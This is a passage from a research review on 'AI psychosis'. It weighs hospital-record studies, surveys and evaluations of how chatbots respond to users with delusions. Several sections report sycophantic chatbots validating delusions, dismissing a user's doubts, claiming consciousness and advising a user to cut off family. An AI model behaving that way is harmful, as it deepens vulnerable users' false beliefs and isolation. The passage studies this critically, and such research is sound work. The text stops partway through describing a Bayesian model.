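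However, radio and television do not answer back, as Torous himself points out. He says he can convincingly tell a patient that the television is not talking to them, because it is a one-way medium, but "AI really does talk to you". Carlbring and Andersson also say that "Books and films do not converse", and that a chatbot's replies can make it seem authoritative or personal. Despite their paper's title, they think interactivity may change the risk.

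The history is therefore evidence against a new illness, but it is little help in judging whether the cause is new. A newly invented drug could cause paranoia that looks just like the paranoia of 1810. Matthews's air loom cannot have made him ill because it was imaginary, whereas ChatGPT is real and sent Ms. A a list of her dead brother's digital footprints.

### Cases that may not be psychosis

James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, told WIRED that "psychosis" is a misnomer and that "AI delusional disorder would be a better term". His comments appeared in Robert Hart's September 2025 article *AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis at All* and are quoted in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder* (O'Toole, 2025), a post to a linguistics mailing list.

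The patients in the article had grandiose delusions and paranoid thoughts, so by the usual definition they were psychotic. The case for MacCabe's term is that the published accounts describe delusions far more often than hallucinations or disordered thinking. His objection seems to be about which kind of psychotic illness these people have, a narrower claim than the headline implies.

The term "AI delusional disorder" also has problems. Tong and colleagues argue that the reported cases look more like schizophrenia than delusional disorder, because the beliefs are often bizarre and the person can no longer function normally. None of the 28 patients at Vanderbilt had a diagnosis of delusional disorder, but this is weaker evidence against the term than it seems, because people with the disorder often cope well enough to stay out of psychiatric care. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and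 colleagues, 2026), which MacCabe also coauthored, uses the more cautious term "AI-associated delusions", which names the symptom without specifying an illness or a cause.

Nielsen and Osler make a different argument, about people who have no delusions. Some users fall in love with a chatbot and grieve when an update changes it. Others believe something false because a chatbot stated it confidently. These reactions are predictable because companies design chatbots to win affection and trust. Nielsen and Osler compare them to mourning a character in a film. A person can react this way and still know what other people take to be real.

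Nielsen and Osler's list of the best-known "AI psychosis" cases shows how broadly people use the label. It includes two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, who died by suicide after long involvement with chatbots. Their deaths are among the most serious harms anyone has linked to chatbots, but Nielsen and Osler describe no delusion in either case. Evidence about psychosis would not settle whether a chatbot contributed to the deaths.

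Calling such people psychotic may also do harm. Someone who fears the label may hide a chatbot relationship from friends, relatives and doctors, the people most likely to notice if it becomes dangerous. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

How many reported cases fall outside psychosis is unknown. Tong and colleagues think the reports probably mix four groups:

- people with a psychotic illness whose delusions happen to be about AI
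- vulnerable people whose psychosis began under stress related to AI
- people with mania or depression whose psychotic symptoms have an AI theme
- people with strongly held ideas that a chatbot has reinforced but that fall short of psychosis

They say the existing reports are not good enough to tell these groups apart. WIRED's "rarely" is therefore as much a guess as the claims in the headlines it was correcting.

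### Existential drift

Nielsen and Osler think that chatbots can be harmful. They propose that long conversations can lead to "existential drift", a gradual change in a person's sense of what is real and ordinary. They contrast this with "epistemic drift", Morrin and colleagues' term for a progressive loss of confidence in shared knowledge, which mainly concerns a person's beliefs.

The idea comes from phenomenology, a branch of philosophy that studies what experience is like. People take most of the world for granted, partly because others live in it too and see it from their own positions. A friend's view supplements yours and sometimes corrects it. A chatbot has no view of its own, since it generates its replies to fit what the user types, but it can feel to the user like another person who sees the same world. Most people also hear from many others, but someone isolated may come to hear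 mainly from the chatbot.

Beth, who half believed that her colleagues were plotting against her, illustrates the difference. In epistemic drift, she becomes surer that the plot exists. In existential drift, the office comes to feel different, so that a closed door looks like a threat before she has formed any belief about it, and her sister's doubts seem to come from someone who doesn't understand how things are. Beth might notice the gap between her world and her sister's, or she might miss it because the chatbot's agreement makes her feel that she still shares a world with someone. Nielsen and Osler think existential drift could be especially insidious, because feeling alone is often how people realize that something has gone wrong.

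Existential drift need not be an illness. Nielsen and Osler compare it to joining a cult or a conspiracy group, except that a cult has other members. They think it may contribute to psychosis, but probably only together with other predispositions. In their view, it becomes psychosis when the person can no longer step back and see the world as others do, though they admit this line is hard to draw.

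The concept is useful for describing someone like Beth before she has a delusion, when a doctor could still help. But Nielsen and Osler acknowledge that it is speculative, and they do not test it on patients or offer a way to measure it. It also makes their position less skeptical than it first appears. They doubt that chatbots can produce psychosis from nothing, because there would then be far more cases, but this is again evidence only against a common effect. And if drift can help to bring on psychosis in people who are predisposed to it, then whatever the illness is called, chatbots are sometimes among its causes.

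### What a name could do

*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) argues for recognizing AI-associated psychosis as a distinct diagnosis. With a name for the pattern, clinicians might notice cases they would otherwise miss and routinely ask about chatbot use when someone first becomes psychotic. Recognition could also encourage research and lead to treatment guidelines. The paper cites gaming as a precedent. The DSM-5 listed Internet Gaming Disorder as a condition for further study, and the ICD-11 added Gaming Disorder in 2018, which drew attention to the problem.

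A shared definition would help researchers count cases. Bergson and colleagues had to invent their own categories, and a hospital that used different ones would get a different number. But a name helps only if people apply it to the same kind of patient, and at present they do not. Listing a condition for further study is a sensible compromise because it gives researchers common criteria to test before doctors use them to diagnose patients.

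Gaming Disorder is a diagnosis for people who cannot control their gaming, not for another illness that gaming is supposed to have caused. The closest equivalent would be a disorder of chatbot use, which is roughly what Karthik Sarma's screening questionnaire at UCSF is meant to detect. A doctor could diagnose problematic chatbot use and schizophrenia in the same patient without deciding which led to the other.

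Nielsen and Osler object to the popular label but see a political use for it, because a frightening name gets attention and puts pressure on companies that face little regulation. They doubt that the pressure lasts long. OpenAI made ChatGPT less agreeable after a public outcry about sycophancy. Users then complained that it had become cold, and within weeks the company made it friendlier again.

Professional bodies do not appear to have proposed diagnostic criteria in 2026. The American Psychological Association, which is separate from the psychiatric association that publishes the DSM, concentrated on safer use. Its magazine article *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026) kept the term in quotation marks and described psychologists as pushing for safeguards. In June the association issued a guide that tells patients to verify a chatbot's advice and to limit their use so that it doesn't crowd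 out sleep, work or other people. epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) also advises clinicians to ask patients whether they use chatbots for support and to watch for dependency or distorted thinking that the chatbot reinforces, which they can do without a new diagnosis.

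## Who was already vulnerable: patient records and surveys

The advice to ask psychiatric patients about chatbots is recent, so researchers studying who had been harmed had to start with what doctors and nurses happened to write down. Groups in Denmark and Tennessee searched hospital notes, and a group in North Carolina surveyed young adults online. Their results show fairly well who these chatbot users were, but much less clearly what would have happened to them without a chatbot.

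### Thirty-eight patients in Denmark

In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the records of psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. They posted an early version of the paper in November 2025, two months before most of the clinicians' interviews.

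Between September 2022 and June 2025, 53,974 patients had at least one contact with these services, and staff wrote more than 10 million notes. The researchers searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten misspellings of each, which ChatGPT generated. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers independently read these notes and judged whether chatbot use might have harmed the patient's mental health.

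The researchers judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. Eleven of these had delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had eating disorders. The others had problems such as mania, obsessions or anxiety, in groups so small that exact numbers might identify someone. News stories often quote the figure of 38, but it covers much more than psychosis.

The standard for possible harm was also low. The instructions to the two readers listed several examples, including a chatbot that was the object of a delusion. Adam would have counted, although he would have fallen ill without a chatbot. Olsen and colleagues say the notes are not evidence of a causal effect, because nobody knows what would have happened if these patients had not used a chatbot.

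Another 32 patients had used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as learning about their symptoms, talking through problems or easing loneliness. A further 20 had used them for practical tasks. The 32 and the 38 can't be used to weigh benefit against harm, because staff probably record worrying habits more often than harmless ones. The line between the groups is also uncertain. Companionship counted as constructive, so the 19-year-old who confided in "Noah" might have looked like a lonely patient who had found company until his doctors learned that he was skipping his pills.

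Only about 1 in 430 patients had a note that mentioned a chatbot. More than half of Americans have used one, and Danish psychiatric patients probably don't differ enough to explain the gap, so the notes must have missed nearly all of the use. Staff did not ask about it systematically, and the search would not have found a note that said only "AI" or named a product that wasn't a search term. Østergaard told Aarhus University that the 38 were "the tip of the iceberg". That is plausible, but the notes also missed harmless use, and we can't tell from them whether most of the missed use was harmful.

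Notes that mentioned chatbots became more common over the period. Østergaard attributes some of the rise to staff becoming more aware of the technology.

Everyone in the study was already in contact with psychiatric services, so it could not show whether chatbots harm only people with a mental illness or also harm people without one. The researchers did not report how many of the 11 patients had delusions before they first used a chatbot. Privacy rules prevented them from describing the cases.

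### Twenty-eight patients in Tennessee

In the Vanderbilt study, Bergson and colleagues searched 578,058 records from 215,712 people who had received mental health care between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. They kept only the 73 patients who had a diagnosed psychotic disorder and whose notes mentioned AI more than incidentally.

They sorted these patients into three groups. In 28, chatbot use had made the psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions that featured AI, but their notes recorded no chatbot use. The remaining 17 had used a chatbot for something neutral, such as looking up recipes. The two raters agreed 86 percent of the time, and a colleague settled the disagreements.

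The raters put patients into the first group only if, based on the notes, a chatbot seemed to have worsened their psychosis. The study therefore can't be used to show that chatbots worsen psychosis, only to describe what the patients were like.

Most of the 28 patients had needed psychiatric care before. Twenty-five had taken psychiatric medication, 24 had received outpatient treatment and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. Seventeen were in their first psychotic episode. If the records refer to treatment before the episode, at least 14 of these 17 had already taken psychiatric medication and at least five had been in a psychiatric hospital, even if all 11 of the other patients had done both. These first-episode patients may have had depression, anxiety or attention problems, as Ms. A did before her first psychosis.

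That leaves three patients with no record of psychiatric medication and four with no record of outpatient treatment. These records are consistent with the Vanderbilt psychologist's report, summarized by Becker's Behavioral Health, of patients with no history of mental illness. But a missing record is weak evidence of good health, since a patient may have been treated elsewhere or needed treatment and never sought it.

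These figures support the view that most people with AI-associated psychosis were already vulnerable in some way, but they don't show that earlier mental illness makes a person more susceptible to chatbots in particular. People with psychosis usually have a psychiatric history, whatever they use a chatbot for. Among patients whose chatbot use was neutral, 94 percent had taken psychiatric medication, compared with 89 percent of those whose psychosis got worse.

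The groups did differ in the share of patients who were in a first episode, which was 61 percent among those whose chatbot use had made them worse, 29 percent among those with delusions about AI and 18 percent among the neutral users. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people whose psychosis is just starting find it confusing and are "hungry for answers". Someone who has had schizophrenia for ten years may already have an explanation for the voices, and may have learned to distrust some of their own ideas.

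This explanation is plausible, but the way doctors take notes could produce the same pattern. A team that meets a psychotic patient for the first time asks what has changed in recent months, and weeks of talking to a chatbot all night would stand out. A long-term patient has many routine appointments, where a remark about asking a chatbot for recipes can easily end up in the notes. Age explains less of the pattern than one might expect. First episodes are more common in younger people, and the patients whose psychosis got worse had a median age of 27.5, against 36.5 for those with delusions about AI. But the neutral users were also young, with a median age of 29, and only three of those 17 were in a first episode.

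### Why a first episode was rarely a "catalyst" case

The raters called the chatbot an amplifier for 18 of the 28 patients (64 percent), the object of the delusion for six (21 percent), and a catalyst for three. They called it a co-author for none, and one patient fitted no role.

Seventeen patients were psychotic for the first time, but the raters judged the chatbot to be a catalyst in only three cases. Even if all three were first episodes, the raters gave the other 14 first-episode patients a different rating.

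Most of the conflict is resolved by the prodrome, a period of milder symptoms that can precede even a first episode and that a chatbot could amplify. The 19-year-old whom Palaniyappan and Krishnadas describe was in his first episode, but his symptoms began before his evenings with Noah took over.

*On the proportion of patients who experience a prodrome prior to psychosis* (Benrimoh, Dlugunovych and colleagues, 2024) pooled 71 articles covering 13,774 patients and estimated that 78 percent of people with psychosis have a prodrome. At that rate, about 13 of the 17 patients at Vanderbilt would have had earlier symptoms and about four would not. The three catalyst ratings are therefore close to the number expected if the raters had used "catalyst" for first-episode patients without earlier symptoms and "amplifier" or "object" for everyone else, regardless of what the chatbot had done.

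The estimate is rough. The results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a prodrome in anywhere from 41 to 94 percent of patients. In a group of 17, that would leave between one and ten people without a recorded prodrome. Most of the studies also asked patients to remember how they had felt before they became ill. Benrimoh and colleagues can't say whether patients without a recorded prodrome never had one or had one that the researchers missed.

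The catalyst rating was even harder to get because it applied only to "previously healthy individuals." Read strictly, that phrase would exclude anyone with a history of psychiatric medication, leaving at most three of the 28 patients. It would also exclude Ms. A, although her doctors published her case as new-onset psychosis. The paper doesn't report how strictly the raters read the phrase, or whether the three patients with no history of psychiatric medication were the three catalyst cases.

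The 64 percent is therefore weak evidence about whether chatbots cause first episodes. A rater who knew about Beth's old suspicions would call her chatbot an amplifier, although it brought her episode forward by three years. The 18 amplifier patients may include some like her, and others who would have become just as ill that month anyway. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the posted draft of the study, concluded that AI most often "exacerbated an existing condition". That may well be true, but the exacerbation put someone like Beth in the hospital when she would otherwise have been well enough to work.

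### Whether raters can tell from the notes

To decide whether a chatbot was a catalyst or an amplifier in a patient's first episode of psychosis, a rater needs to know when her symptoms began and when her heavy chatbot use began, but the notes mainly show when she came to the hospital.

Bergson and colleagues counted an episode as a patient's first if the team recorded the AI interaction when the patient first came to psychiatric care with psychotic symptoms. People have often been psychotic for some time by then. In *Prodromal symptoms and the duration of untreated psychosis*, half of the adults had been psychotic for at least 58 days before treatment, and half of the younger patients for at least 91 days. A woman who started talking to a chatbot six weeks before she reached the hospital might already have been fully psychotic when she started, yet her relatives would reasonably remember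 the psychosis beginning around the time she started using it.

How much of a prodrome a rater can see depends on who kept the notes. Using records from London mental health services, Inns and colleagues found an earlier psychotic symptom in about 85 percent of first-episode patients. *Patterns of symptoms before a diagnosis of first episode psychosis* used British family doctors' records to compare 3,045 patients in the five years before their diagnosis with 12,180 other people. The doctors had noted mood symptoms in 48 percent of the patients and 11 percent of the others, but problems with perception in only 5 percent of the patients. The two studies counted different symptoms, and the London patients were already known to mental health services. Still, a patient who had told only a family doctor about feeling low could easily appear from the records to have gone from mild depression to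 psychosis because of a chatbot.

The opposite error is also possible. A doctor who has diagnosed a first episode of psychosis may ask about odd experiences in the past year, and almost anyone can remember a few. A rater who reads about them in the notes will count them as "preexisting symptoms" and classify the chatbot as an amplifier, even if the experiences would never have led to anything.

The raters agreed on the chatbot's role 83 percent of the time, which shows that they applied the categories in much the same way, but both could still be wrong if the note they read was incomplete. Notes are particularly likely to lack details of the conversations. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review on patients' use of chatbots, some patients who developed psychosis hid what they told a chatbot, though not that they used one. A doctor who knows that a patient "uses ChatGPT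 a lot" knows little about whether its replies encouraged a delusion.

Bergson and colleagues recommend following patients over time and collecting their chat logs. By the fall of 2026, the group at UCSF had begun inviting patients to send in their logs, according to UCSF Magazine.

### Cases after GPT-4o

Staff at Vanderbilt recorded 24 of the 28 cases after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that became known for sycophancy. Bergson and colleagues note the timing but say that their study cannot establish causation.

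Chatbot use grew quickly throughout the period. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had about 700 million users by July 2025. As more people use chatbots, more people with psychosis will use them too, so later months will have more cases even if no model is worse than another.

Growth in chatbot use alone could produce roughly the timing seen in these cases. The study covered about 40 months, of which roughly 17 came before GPT-4o's release. If use grew steadily from zero over the whole period and every hour of use carried the same risk, about 81 percent of use, and about 23 of the 28 cases, would have come after the release. The actual number was 24. Real growth was less even, and a different assumption would give a different figure.

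Doctors were also paying more attention. Newspapers began reporting on delusions and chatbots in 2025, and a psychiatrist who had read those stories would be more likely to ask about ChatGPT and write down the answer. This could also explain the rise in the Danish notes.

The notes don't show that the 24 patients used GPT-4o. They mention ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases, and by October 2025 ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5, so some of the later patients had probably been using a model other than GPT-4o.

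GPT-4o could still have caused several of these cases through sycophancy, and a study of 28 patients would struggle to detect it. A better test would compare the number of cases per user before and after a model's release, or check whether that number falls when a company withdraws a model that people still use heavily. Both tests would require usage data that companies have but hospitals lack.

### Young adults with early symptoms

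Hospital records leave out people who never reached a hospital, but surveys can include them. In July 2025, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 for *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analyzed 952 responses after excluding people who skipped too many questions or failed an attention check.

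The survey measured psychosis risk with a 21-item questionnaire about unusual experiences and how distressing they were. A score of 20 or more put a person in the elevated-risk group, which had 267 people (28 percent). Far fewer people than that will ever develop psychosis. A high score is only a reason for a clinician to examine someone, so the survey is mostly about people with mild symptoms, some of whom may be in a prodrome.

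People at elevated risk were about as likely as others to have tried a chatbot (about 90 percent compared to 88 percent), but they used chatbots more often. Among people who had used chatbots, 22 percent of the elevated-risk group used them several times a day, compared to 10 percent of the low-risk group (an odds ratio of 2.56). The elevated-risk group also had about twice the odds of starting six or more conversations a day.

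The people at elevated risk did not have noticeably longer conversations. About 13 percent of them typically spent more than half an hour per session, compared with 10 percent of the low-risk group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper's abstract is misleading here because it lists more than 30 minutes a day among the kinds of intensive use that were more common at elevated risk. The result matters because clinicians often name long conversations as a danger. However, a question about half an hour can't distinguish a long homework session from talking until dawn, so the survey is weak evidence about the kind of conversation that worries clinicians.

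Of the 113 people who used chatbots several times a day, 53 were at elevated risk of psychosis and 60 were not. A doctor who assumed that every such user was at elevated risk would be wrong more often than right, even with this questionnaire's low bar for elevated risk.

People at elevated and low risk differed more clearly in why they used chatbots. Psychosis risk scores rose with use for emotional support. The correlation was moderate, at 0.33 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and accounts for about 11 percent of the variation between people. The correlations with learning and with getting tasks done were less than half as large. In the elevated-risk group, 46.5 percent regarded a chatbot as a therapist, compared with 22 percent of the low-risk group, and half regarded one as a friend, compared with 29 percent.

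Buck and Maheux also wrote 16 statements about delusion-like experiences with AI and asked people whether they agreed. In the elevated-risk group, about 13 to 31 percent of people agreed with each statement. For example, 17 percent agreed that "AI provides me facts about how others are working to harm me", compared with 3 percent of the low-risk group, and 24 percent said that AI helped them make sense of secret messages meant only for them, compared with 7 percent.

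These numbers are striking, but agreeing with some of the statements is weak evidence of a delusion. About a quarter of the elevated-risk group agreed that AI interacts with them in a special way because of who they are, which is true of a chatbot that stores personal details. The statement with the most agreement, that AI is an attempt by powerful people to control the world, is a political opinion that many people without symptoms hold.

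The comparison is also partly circular. The researchers put people in the elevated-risk group because they reported unusual ideas, then found that they reported more unusual ideas about AI. Buck and Maheux call the finding intuitive and acknowledge that the measures may overlap. A person who tends to agree with any survey statement would score high on both. Still, the figures suggest that conversations with chatbots about such ideas are common enough for the replies to matter.

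### Why one survey cannot show direction

The survey measured symptoms and chatbot use at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Someone who was already ill when they turned to a chatbot and someone whom a chatbot made worse would both have reported symptoms and heavy use.

A third factor could also cause both the symptoms and the heavy chatbot use. For example, a student whose partner leaves her in May might sleep badly, begin to feel that people are laughing at her, and talk to a chatbot because she is lonely. By July she might have symptoms and use a chatbot several times a day, though neither caused the other. Buck and Maheux note that people at elevated risk are also more likely to use the internet heavily, and that loneliness contributes to compulsive internet use. At least part of the link therefore probably has nothing to do with what chatbots say.

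A second survey of the same people six months later would help. Researchers could check whether, among people who had the same symptoms in July, those who used chatbots more had worse symptoms in January. If they did, their July symptoms couldn't explain the difference, though something that happened in between, such as a breakup in September, still could.

Even the order of events can be misleading. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on assessing chatbot safety, lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the less obvious harms of chatbot use, and says all three may come before a marked breakdown. A researcher who saw lost sleep and withdrawal appear two months before an episode could not tell from the timing whether a chatbot or the illness had caused them.

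### The clinicians' risk factors

There is little evidence from chatbot users for most of the risk factors that clinicians named in January. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on "AI psychosis", six of which were conceptual. The seventh tested chatbots on invented users. The Danish and Vanderbilt researchers didn't report how their patients had slept, and Buck and Maheux didn't report on sleep either.

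There is somewhat more evidence for drug use, though it comes mainly from single patients. One is the man Shah and Morrin treated. Another is a patient at Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center, whom *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes as having both AI psychosis and substance-induced psychosis. At Vanderbilt, one of the 28 patients had a diagnosis of substance-induced psychosis. Others may have used drugs without receiving that diagnosis, since a patient with schizophrenia may also use cannabis.

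John Torous later told the Harvard Gazette that the real risks were exchanging thousands of messages with a chatbot, believing that it is sentient, and perhaps speaking to it aloud instead of typing. He based this on public reports of people who came to harm, which often mention these features. Nobody has compared those people with users who did the same things and stayed well.

The table sets the factors that clinicians named against the evidence from people who used chatbots.

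| Risk factor | Evidence from chatbot users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An existing psychotic disorder | 11 of the 28 patients in Bergson and colleagues were past their first episode | The study included only people with a psychotic disorder |
| Early or mild psychotic symptoms | 17 of the 28 were in a first episode; Buck and Maheux found more frequent use at elevated risk | Notes may miss a prodrome, and one survey can't show direction |
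| Family history of psychosis | None of the three studies reported it | Relatives may not know or say |
| Lost sleep | Single cases, such as Ms. A | Could be a cause of the illness, a symptom, or an effect of the chatbot |
| Alcohol and other drugs | One of the 28, and the cases from Shah and Morrin and Caldwell and Ho | Drugs alone can cause psychosis |
| Isolation and loneliness | Use for emotional support rose with risk scores in Buck and Maheux | An indirect measure of loneliness, which can also be an early symptom |
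| Stress, loss or crisis | Single cases, such as Ms. A's grief for her brother | No comparison with grieving users who stayed well |
| Prescribed stimulants and magical thinking | Ms. A | One patient |
| Unstable mood | 7 of the 28 had bipolar disorder, against 3 of 17 neutral users | Small numbers, and bipolar disorder can cause psychosis without a chatbot |
| Difficulty tolerating anxiety, unsettled identity | None from the three studies | Clinical impression |
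| Autism | None from the three studies | Clinical impression |
| Long or intense conversations | Frequent use was more common at elevated risk, but sessions over half an hour were not | The survey did not ask about conversations lasting many hours |
| Believing the chatbot is sentient | People at elevated risk more often saw a chatbot as a friend or therapist | Someone can call a chatbot a friend without thinking it is conscious |
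| Speaking aloud instead of typing | None from the three studies | Torous himself says "perhaps" |

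## Whether chatbot replies change what people believe

Hospital notes and surveys contain little about what the chatbots replied, although the usual account of how a chatbot could harm someone is that its replies validate delusional statements and so make the person more convinced of them. There is good evidence that chatbots validate delusions, but much less that this strengthens them.

Suppose Beth tells a chatbot that her colleagues are plotting against her, and it replies that her suspicion is reasonable. The transcript would show that the chatbot validated her belief, but not that the reply strengthened it, because she might have been just as certain the next morning if the chatbot had disagreed or if she hadn't talked to it. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Dynamics of Delusion* that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, so we can't assume that a more skeptical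 reply would have helped her.

### Single prompts to ChatGPT

The Columbia group that includes Ragy Girgis and Amandeep Jutla tested how ChatGPT responds to psychotic statements. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) used 79 prompts that expressed suspicion, grandiosity, disturbed perception or disorganized thinking, and 79 neutral control prompts of similar length and wording. They described the psychotic prompts as "first-person statements an individual experiencing psychosis could plausibly make to ChatGPT" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). They put all 158 prompts to the free version of ChatGPT, to GPT-4o and to GPT-5 Auto, a newer paid version, and got 474 replies.

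Clinicians scored each reply 0 if it was completely appropriate, 1 if somewhat appropriate and 2 if completely inappropriate. They did not know which version of ChatGPT had produced each reply, and another clinician checked a random subset of the scores, according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*. But they must have known which prompts were psychotic, because they had to read the prompts to judge the replies.

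NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology* reports that most replies to the control prompts were completely appropriate. All three versions of ChatGPT did much worse on the psychotic prompts. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports that, for the free version, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for psychotic prompts as for control prompts. For GPT-5 Auto, they were about nine times as high.

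An odds ratio of 43 doesn't mean that flawed replies were 43 times as common. In an invented example where 2 percent of replies to control prompts were flawed, it would mean that about 47 percent of replies to psychotic prompts were flawed, making them about 23 times as common. This may be why PsyPost's headline gives 26 times for the free version.

GPT-5 did better than the free version when the researchers compared them directly. But the journal's publisher, JAMA Network, noted in its news release that the confidence intervals for the three versions overlapped. The exact size of the improvement is therefore uncertain.

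The study is strong evidence that ChatGPT handled psychotic statements badly, but "inappropriate" is a broader category than "validating". According to Psychiatric News, a good reply should, among other things, recognize the psychosis, avoid reinforcing it, treat it as urgent and suggest where to get help. Shen and colleagues gave one overall score and plan to assess these separately later. A reply that neither agreed with a delusion nor suggested seeing a doctor could therefore have lost points. Shen and colleagues also tested single prompts, whereas the patients clinicians worry about had usually been talking to a chatbot for weeks.

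### Nineteen people's conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from 19 people's chatbot conversations. Some had answered a survey about psychological harm from chatbots, which the researchers advertised through a private social media site, public announcements and word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people emotionally harmed by AI, and a few came through journalists. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. Where they could identify the chatbot, it was usually GPT-4o.

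There were too many messages to read closely, so a language model labeled them. It counted a message as endorsing a delusion if the message seemed to express real belief in something impossible or highly implausible, rather than a joke, metaphor or story. By this measure, the chatbots endorsed delusions in 59,822 messages, which made up 29 percent of the chatbot's messages for the average participant. Users endorsed delusions in 27,677 messages, or about 15 percent of theirs.

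Chatbot replies are often much longer than the messages they answer, so they have more room for at least one delusional sentence. A higher share of delusional messages from chatbots therefore doesn't show that the chatbots were leading and the users following. The labels are also imperfect. When people checked a sample of 20 chatbot messages, they agreed with the language model's label on nine of the 12 it had marked as endorsing a delusion, and they found two others that it had missed.

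A more important limitation is that Moore and colleagues looked for people who had been deluded and felt that a chatbot had harmed them. A person whose chatbot had talked them out of a delusion would have had little reason to take part. So the 29 percent describes what happened in some very bad cases, and we can't use it to estimate how often chatbots endorse delusions in general, or even with psychotic users. The researchers also had no official diagnoses for the participants.

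In the logs, chatbots sometimes supplied material that the user didn't already have, as ChatGPT did when it listed "digital footprints" for Ms. A. One participant came to believe that they had invented a way to see into the future, based partly on a chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics. Another, who was still testing a belief in AI sentience, showed a chatbot articles and comments from acquaintances that cast doubt on it. The chatbot dismissed them, which is more worrying than agreeing with a belief that was already settled. The chatbot also persuaded this person that they were in danger because they had discovered something that others were trying to suppress.

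### Newer models

GPT-4o produced most of the replies in those logs, so later models might behave differently. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, tested five models in December 2025. One of the researchers had earlier played a depressed and isolated man called Lee in a 116-turn conversation with an OpenAI model. During it, Lee became convinced that the world is a computer simulation, and the chatbot took the name "Anima" and claimed to be conscious.

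The researchers then gave each of the five models either the whole conversation, only its first 50 turns, or none of it, followed by a new message from Lee. In one message he proposed stopping his psychiatric medication, and in another he asked for help hiding his beliefs from his clinicians. People rated the replies from 0 to 3 on several kinds of risky behavior, such as accepting the delusion, adding to it or advising Lee to act on it.

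The models fell into two groups by average risk score. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.91, Gemini 3 Pro 1.60 and GPT-4o 1.51, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.26 and GPT-5.2 Instant 0.12. When Lee proposed cutting off his family, Grok suggested blocking their texts, changing his phone number and moving if necessary, even with no earlier conversation to influence it.

GPT-4o's risk score rose as the conversation grew, from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with 50 turns and 2.12 with all 116. Near the end, Lee asked whether he was unwell, and GPT-4o assured him that "the glitches are real". Replies from Claude and GPT-5.2 challenged the delusion or expressed concern for Lee more strongly when the models had more of the history. A test that used only opening messages would have missed both changes.

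These results come from one invented user and mostly from one reply per prompt. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used real conversations. They chose 589 short excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, all from the logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions, and had newer models write their own replies at each point. The table gives the share of replies with "delusional" content, which includes claiming to be sentient, claiming abilities the chatbot lacks, and mystical talk of awakening, as well as endorsing a delusion.

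| Source of the replies | Share with delusional content |
|---|---|
| The original chatbots | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

The rate for the original chatbots is so high because the researchers chose those passages for their bad replies. GPT-4o wrote most of those replies, but its rate was only 50.3 percent when the researchers ran it again. Some of that drop is expected because the researchers had selected the model's worst replies before rerunning it. The original chatbots may also have had stored memories of the user or hidden instructions that the test left out. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the rerun of GPT-4o is therefore a fairer measure of progress, and by that measure the rate fell by about two thirds.

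Newer or larger models were not always better, however. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Grok 4.20 did worse than either. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed a bond with the user in 27 percent of its replies, compared with about 14 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 model scored all the replies, and OpenAI and Google helped to fund the work, so an independent repeat of the comparison with human raters would be useful.

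The two studies seem to disagree about long conversations. GPT-5.4 produced delusional content about 4 percentage points more often with 100 more messages of history, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.2, became safer over the conversation with Lee. Perhaps Lee's delusions were easier to recognize, since by the end he thought he was the administrator of a simulated universe, while a real user may drift for weeks between screenwriting, physics and romance.

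The length of an exchange may also matter. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) had four trained evaluators rate 449 "model-days" of replies as delusions escalated. They argue that a model's safety depends on how early it recognizes the problem, whether it keeps treating it as one, and whether it then responds correctly. A model that raised concerns at first but dropped them a few days later could still have a respectable average score.

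These tests leave little doubt that many chatbots validate delusions, and that some do so far less than others. Validation therefore depends partly on how companies build their chatbots. But the tests didn't measure any real person's beliefs, since Lee was fictional and the 18 users never saw the new replies.

### How a rational user could become certain of something false

A mathematical model gives one reason to expect validation to strengthen beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence. She has no illness and reasons correctly, but she doesn't know the chatbot is sycophantic.

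They use the safety of vaccines as an example, but the model works equally well for Beth. Suppose there is no plot at her office, and she starts out 50 percent sure that there is one. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

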